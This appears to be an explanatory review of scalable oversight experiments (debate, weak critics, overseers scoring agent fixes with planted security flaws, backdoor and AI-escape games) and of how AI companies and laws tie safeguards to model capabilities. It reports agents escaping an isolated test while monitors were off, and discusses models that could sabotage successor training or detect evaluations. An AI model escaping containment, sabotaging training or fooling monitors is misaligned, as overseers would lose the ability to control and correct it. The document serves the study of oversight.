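In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a weak model only to suggest how to improve an answer, which is less demanding than labelling or judging it. They first tested this without training. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, answered a question, a model with 3.8 billion weights criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. Given 16 attempts at each question, Phi-4 got at least one correct answer to 90.4% of hard science questions, up from 83.8%. On a test of following instructions, the figure rose from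 77.8% to 90.8%.

The critiques may explain only part of the second gain. Jin and colleagues also tested critiques that had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Even with these, Phi-4 scored 88.0% on following instructions, so much of the improvement may come from having a chance to revise. On the science questions, however, such critiques removed the gain entirely.

They then trained the stronger model to answer as if it had already received a helpful critique, a method they call on-policy critique distillation. In each round, the model answered questions, received critiques and revised its answers. They used a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The model then learned to give similar answers without seeing the critique.

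Phi-4's average score on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still 68.7% at the end. On science questions, for which Jin and colleagues used a smaller pair of models, the average rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. Choosing the best moment to stop and filtering the critiques both require known answers. The method may therefore be a good way to use answers that people already have, but these experiments do not show that it works without them.

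### Restraining agents

Overman and Bayati tested their method for overseeing agents on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to add. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every fix, each seeing only four other files from the project.

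| Method | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept flaws close to the 5% target, but this is weak evidence of the overseers' skill, because the researchers told the system after each choice whether the fix contained a flaw, and it adjusted its caution accordingly. A better measure is how many problems the system solved at a given rate of flaws.

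By that measure, the overseers seem to have added little. If a developer ignored them and chose the most thorough fix in a random 9% of cases and the least thorough fix in the rest, about 5% of the chosen fixes would contain a flaw. The chosen fixes would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% using the overseers.

The results were better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as before. Overman and Bayati show that their guarantee can still hold with limited delays and errors in reports of harm, but reliable reports may be rare outside an experiment.

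### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, but 75% if the consultant gives its own answer and is right three times out of four. Debate therefore looks more useful in experiments that make consultants defend wrong answers. For a developer, the more relevant baseline is usually the best judgement it could get without debate.

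How much a debate helps also depends on the judge. A judge who already knows the answer doesn't need a debate, and one who can't check any of the arguments can only guess whom to believe. This may be why debate did not help the weakest judges in some experiments. Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds of debate helped a weaker judge more, but that judge was a capable model that they had prevented from reasoning at length.

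Experiments on training also measure something different from experiments on judging. In Wells and colleagues' work, the judge made more mistakes as training went on, while the solver gave more correct answers. Measuring only the judge would have made the method look like a failure. The critic's spurious objections are still a failure if the aim is an honest critic as well as a correct solver.

### From small gaps to large ones

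Engels measured how an overseer's success changes as the capability gap between it and its opponent widens. Pairs of language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In one, the overseer inspects a program for a backdoor, a hidden flaw added on purpose. In another, it tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping. The third is Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, and the fourth is debate, with the judge as overseer.

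The experiment used Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts the winner from the difference between two players' ratings:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

Engels gave each model a rating for every role in the game and fitted lines showing how these ratings change with general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

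The lines predict that an overseer facing an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability wins 9.4% of escape games, 10.0% of backdoor games and 13.5% of Mafia games. It wins 51.7% of debates, but a judge could win 50% by guessing. These predictions assume the best number of intermediate overseers, and success falls further as the gap grows.

The table sets these results beside the other recent experiments.

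| Experiment | Task | Supervisor | Gap | Result against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Hard questions | People without expertise | GPT-4 right on 75% in the first study | No overall gain |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about technology | People without expertise | Not measured on a common scale | +16.3 points after debate, no gain after consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and puzzles | Weaker AI judge | 8.5 to 50 points in problems solved | +7 to +16 points for three pairs, none for two |
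| Kenton and colleagues | Training on math | Weaker AI judge | Near zero at first, 8 points at the peak | +2.1 points at the peak, and no later collapse |
| Jin and colleagues | Training on science questions | Weaker AI critic | Model 2.4 times the critic's size | +4.4 points at best, +1.0 at the end |
| Overman and Bayati | Software fixes | Ten weaker AI overseers | Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet 4.6 | +2.3 points over the safest choice, with 5% flawed fixes |
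| Engels | Four games | Weaker AI overseer | 400 Elo points | 9–14% success in three games, near chance in debate |

Debate can help even when the judge is much worse at solving the problems than the model it is judging. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and its judge only 12.5%, yet debate improved the judge's score by 14 points. The judge could check a specific objection to a solution that it could not have found itself, which supports the main idea behind debate. Whether debate helps depends on whether the critic can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check, and none of these experiments shows that this will remain possible with a superhuman model.

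Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a wide capability gap between overseer and model could cause entirely different kinds of failure. They suggest that developers could avoid a wide gap by using a chain of overseers, in which each generation of models judges the next, so that the gap at each step stays small, as in the experiments. But Engels calculated the results of such chains from single games and did not run a whole chain. If small gaps are the reason for trusting the method, developers need to measure the gap before each new step.

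The experiments are also easier than the intended use. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer or an expert can check, but developers most need oversight for work such as planning research, where the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement. The dishonest models were also usually following instructions to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. They call this a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to mislead its supervisors might be harder to correct.

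### Use in production

Kenton and colleagues' experiment comes closest to how developers train commercial models, since it used a capable Gemini model and Google DeepMind's own training algorithm. It was still a research run, and they call the results an encouraging early step. As of October 2026, no developer is documented as using such methods in production, but some may, because companies do not publish every detail of their training.

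The time and tuning that debate training requires may be one obstacle. To keep the training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the size of each adjustment to the weights to a quarter. Only about half of each batch of training examples taught the model to solve problems, while the other half taught it to criticise. Debate therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy than training on the judge alone, and the critic's word limit needed careful tuning.

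## How do companies tie safeguards to a model's capabilities?

Scalable oversight is still mostly at the research stage, so a company can't count on having it when a much more capable model arrives. Under staged capability control, the company therefore promises in advance how it will respond to such a model. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI.

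### If-then commitments

Anthropic calls such promises if-then commitments. Making one takes four steps, shown here for biological weapons:

1. The company names a threat, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree using a model to make a weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold. In this case, that is a model that can significantly help such a person make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
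3. It tests new models for that ability.
4. If a model passes the threshold, the company adds the safeguards it promised or makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in a given setting.

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), an essay on the rewrite of its policy, Anthropic says it also hoped that staff would build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them, that competitors would copy the policy, and that a crossed threshold would give governments a reason to act.

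OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's framework, publishing similar ones within months. Anthropic developed its weapons classifiers to meet its own standard. Governments moved more slowly, partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold.

### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model could significantly help an amateur make a weapon. The first version of its policy relied on tests chosen in advance. From October 2024, the policy instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, so doubt about Claude Opus 4 was enough to trigger the safeguards.

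It is still unclear how much biological risk Anthropic's models pose. They now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon in a real laboratory with their help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic concludes that this "zone of ambiguity" left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

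Switching on a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

### Test intervals and safety buffers

Companies keep improving a model after testing it, so test results can become outdated. In its early policies, Anthropic limited how far its models could advance between tests and aimed to set a warning level some way below each capability threshold.

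Both rules measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, each of these triples in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If the rate of progress doubles, two years' growth happens in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment whenever effective compute had risen 4-fold. If effective compute grows *g*-fold in a year, the number of months between assessments is

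$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln g}$$

A 4-fold increase would take about 7.6 months if growth were 9-fold a year and 3.8 months if it were 81-fold. Anthropic also had to repeat the assessment after six months' worth of post-training improvements. That limit would probably come first at the slower rate, and the 4-fold rule would at the faster rate.

Testing every 3.8 months would be a burden. The first version of the policy set a three-month limit between tests, and Anthropic found that this led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Anthropic therefore doubled the limit to six months, but faster progress would shorten the interval most of the way back to three.

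The safety buffer is the distance between the alarm and the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a 6-fold buffer, so that a model would trigger the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the alarm. By the next test its effective compute has risen 4-fold, to two thirds of the dangerous level, and it triggers the alarm. The company then has until effective compute grows another 1.5-fold to get its safeguards ready. That growth takes 2.2 months at the slower rate and 1.1 months at the faster one.

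This works only if someone can predict what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024, in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It had no technique for making such predictions with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and required only informal estimates of how further scaling would affect test results. It considered the danger minimal as long as abilities rose smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

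The same review found that one round of tests had run three days late and, more seriously, that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. If a test underestimates a model's ability, the real buffer is smaller than planned.

Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones every three to six months, regardless of how much effective compute has grown. In that time, effective compute grows 1.7- to 3-fold at the slower rate in the example, and 3- to 9-fold at the faster one. Models can therefore advance further between reports when progress speeds up. Anthropic makes up for part of this with extra analyses. For example, it must publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage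 or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

### Four thresholds and two sets of plans

Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026. For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks all leading developers should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known types of chemical and biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are | A strong argument that the model or its stolen weights do not make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
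| **New types of chemical and biological weapons:** a model replaces the rare specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, but covering well-funded attackers |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** a model with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the remaining risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
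| **Automated research:** AI could replace the company's researchers or doubles the pace of progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious staff with full access, and the AI systems themselves |

For now, the sabotage threshold matters most inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or evidence about its own safety.

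The industry recommendations are much stricter than Anthropic's own plans. For the second and fourth thresholds, they would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research institute. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against states stealing model weights. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

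Anthropic promises to meet stricter standards in some situations, depending on its competitors. Two of these promises apply to models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

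Neither promise would apply if even one competitor in a close race was careless or secretive. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if the cost is similar, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### From lists of controls to safety cases

Anthropic used to promise specific controls instead of a strong argument. In 2023 it defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own list of required controls. The lists for ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, but Anthropic left those for ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it did not yet know what models several generations away would need.

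Anthropic then relaxed the requirements. In October 2024 it replaced detailed instructions for ASL-3 with the results the safeguards had to achieve. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the level's security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak. The argument is plausible, but the change also shows how easily a company can alter its own standard when it has to meet it.

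Version 3.0, published in February 2026, abandoned fixed lists for future levels as too rigid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead makes its case on misalignment through eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models and the results of alignment tests. The company also claims that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment did exist.

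The case therefore doesn't depend on any single claim. But several claims rely on tests, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as one limitation because it may be more common than the company believes.

A safety case can deal with models that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls, because judging the argument means weighing evidence that may be secret. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

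For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models (marginal risk). The Trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

Outsiders have begun to review these cases. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact their review, although the company made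 no redactions.

Companies can also keep reusing an old case. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model's greater ability to act covertly weakened some of the case's claims but did not change its conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this for now, but worries that a company that examines only the latest small change could keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible.

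### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem, in which a step that would help if every company took it can backfire if only one does. If a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the public still faces the danger from their models. The developers with the weakest safeguards then set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

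The strictest safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to make its higher levels easy to meet because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

According to Williams and Freund, another problem with the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. The declaration would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

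The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The next version extended this to any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So in principle Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

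Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would warn the rest of the world more convincingly than a report admitting to high risk, because pausing would require a sacrifice. They became more positive after studying the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding.

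They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. They argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They suggest it also make promises that would hardly slow it down and that it could keep whatever its competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. This suggestion is hard to answer, because the collective-action argument explains why a company might not pause alone but not why it would avoid such promises.

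Others accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly. But he argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. One commenter on the post recalls Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying that people should hold the company to it. If they did, the exception in the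 text is only a partial defence.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The fourth threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. OpenAI warned in its first framework, in 2023, that the resulting burst of progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts. Models could then reach every other threshold sooner than planned.

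Anthropic at first also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed the threshold. By then, Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of what the threshold would have required.

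Under Version 3.4, Anthropic considers the remaining threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For this second condition, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

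Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR found that the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The employees may have overestimated their gains, and research also depends on things that AI assistance does not increase, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

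METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal data, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A few days later, Anthropic published its own estimate of 1.88 with Mythos 5.2, giving a range of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold but called the judgement uncertain.

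The next day, November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future. Acting on expectations makes sense because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

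Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 too. When Anthropic recalculated its estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher, so the company could not rule out a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it only plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

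The disagreement is about the burden of proof. In 2025, Anthropic acted on biological weapons risk because it could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Before acting on automated research, it has to conclude that a doubling has happened or will happen. An estimate of 1.88 with a range that extends above and below 2 would trigger a rule like the first, but might not trigger one like the second.

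Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectations. In its filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much faster it expects progress to become, and its redactions prevented METR from discussing Anthropic's forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic has to carry out its own plan, but it does not have to stop. It had already finished one part of the plan in October 2026, an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions must also undergo outside review. Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors also apply, but only if it has the required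 evidence about those competitors.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two capability levels for each. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. Google calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels".

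The table compares how the three companies treat AI research.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months | AI can fully automate the work of any team devoted to improving AI, at roughly the same cost |
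| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trustees | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google, through internal review |
| If safeguards are missing | No general duty to stop | High: no release. Critical: development stops too | No public release or high-risk internal use before a review of the safeguards, but training can continue |

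A company whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI counts as Critical. The companies' lists of threats also differ. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its four thresholds, although it rates its models' cyber abilities separately.

OpenAI's written rule is the strictest, because it requires development itself to stop if safeguards are lacking at the Critical level. But OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. At all three companies, the people who make these judgements work for the developer or sit on bodies it set up.

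## Must safeguards be ready before training, internal use or release?

Companies set different deadlines for safeguards. When safeguards are missing, Google's rules let training continue, whereas OpenAI's require development to stop at its Critical level. No single deadline suits every safeguard, because different harms become possible at different points in a model's life. Attackers can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Once staff start using the model, it can affect research, code and later models. After release, outsiders can misuse it, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them.

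Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model in March, staff start using it in April and the company releases it in July. If the company first tests the model in June, it can still add filters before release. But by then it has protected the weights for three months with security it chose without knowing how dangerous the model was, and the model has had two months in which it could have tampered with the company's code.

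### Training: protecting the weights

Saved copies of the weights become more valuable as training goes on. A thief who takes them can use the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. An intruder might also alter the weights, for example to plant a backdoor. Security therefore has to work before training gives the model a dangerous ability.

RAND's scale ranks security by the attackers it can probably stop:

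- **Level 1:** amateurs
- **Level 2:** professionals who attack when they see an easy opportunity
- **Level 3:** criminal groups and insiders
- **Level 4:** routine operations by leading state hackers
- **Level 5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

A safety framework published by METR calls for at least Level 3. Its measures include encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them and guarding against insiders. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 for the whole industry, but would adjust that level to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by credible safety rules.

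Security takes a long time to build. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky stressed how much effort even the company's current protections had taken. If a developer starts work on Level 4 only after a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model's weights remain exposed until the work is done.

### Internal use: assessment before access

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before release. Tests before release are not enough, as the incident of July 2026 shows. Most of the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to them.

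A model used inside the company can also do harm that continues after it is switched off. Suppose it helps write the software that selects training data for its successor, and adds a hidden flaw. Switching off the first model would not repair the successor, and if the first model also helped write the safety tests, the successor might pass them despite the flaw.

Anthropic suggests that an argument against such sabotage could at first rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As models improve, it would need some combination of four things:

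- restrictions on which systems the model can reach, with review of its code
- tests showing that it cannot commit serious sabotage unnoticed
- monitoring of what it does inside the company
- evidence that it does not tend to deceive or sabotage its users

Employees are a risk too, because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that even the chief executive could not easily bypass.

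Staff have to run a model to assess it, so some internal use must come before the assessment is complete. A developer can start with a few copies cut off from the internet and the company's code, then widen access as results come in. In July, agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test while OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off, so monitoring has to start with the first test.

Public reporting comes even later. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model keeps outsiders informed, but the July agents did their damage within days.

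### Release and open weights

Safeguards against misuse must work on the day outsiders get access. As long as the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can improve the filters, ban users or withdraw the model. It can also begin with a small group of vetted customers. Mistakes in these safeguards are therefore usually easier to correct than theft of the model.

Publishing the weights removes those options. Before doing so, a developer needs to test modified versions of the model that an attacker could produce, including ones with the refusal training removed and extra training on dangerous material. The developer also needs to leave a safety margin, because attackers can apply better techniques discovered later to copies they already have.

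Some safeguards need preparation long before the harm they prevent becomes possible. If a developer wants to publish a model that never learned about dangerous pathogens, it has to filter the training data before pretraining begins. If the developer discovers just before publication that the model has this knowledge, it might have to train the model again.

### What the law requires at each point

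The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with the most computing power and puts most of its duties on large companies. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

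The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU. *Article 51* (European Commission) sets the compute threshold for these models. Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that drafted its safety chapter.

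The table gives the main requirements. Operations are the individual calculations performed during training.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, plus others the Commission designates |
| **Companies with the main duties** | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Any provider of a covered model |
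| **Training** | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The same, and file a disclosure statement before developing a model | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, and protect the model and its hardware. Code: quick tests at chosen points |
| **Internal use** | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Assess and reduce risks from development and use. Code: quick tests, which can lead to a full assessment |
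| **Release** | Publish summaries of risk assessments by the day of release | The same | Code: complete a full assessment first |
| **Open weights** | No extra safeguard beyond the release rules | No extra safeguard beyond the release rules | The duties for systemic risk still apply |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
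| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025, and enforcement since August 2, 2026. Models released before the first date have until August 2, 2027 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws mostly let companies choose their own standards. California requires a large developer to explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but does not set a limit on that risk. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Breaking a promise in its Responsible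 Scaling Policy therefore does not automatically break the law.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments made the summaries of risk from internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In both states, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophe follows, and by then a warning to the government would be of little use.

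Of the three, only New York requires a large company to file a disclosure statement before developing a covered model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the model's safety. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

The EU's rules come closer to making acceptable risk a condition for proceeding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the Code promise to decide whether to continue development, release or use based on whether the risk is acceptable. Each signatory still defines what it considers acceptable and must justify that definition. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant companies have signed.

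The Commission can now demand access to a model, require safeguards, or order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. A recall can end a company's own service, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, *Article 101* of the AI Act allows a fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The state laws may also face legal challenges. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

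### Why the laws count compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists. Suppose it trains on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would pass the EU's compute threshold after about 2.9 days and the American one after about 29. The developer plans the number of chips and the length of the run in advance, so it knows which laws will apply.

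The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the Commission, expects companies to estimate compute before a large training run and give notice if the total will pass the threshold, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Act's duties then apply from the start of pretraining, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. SB 53 also covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use enough compute to pass its threshold.

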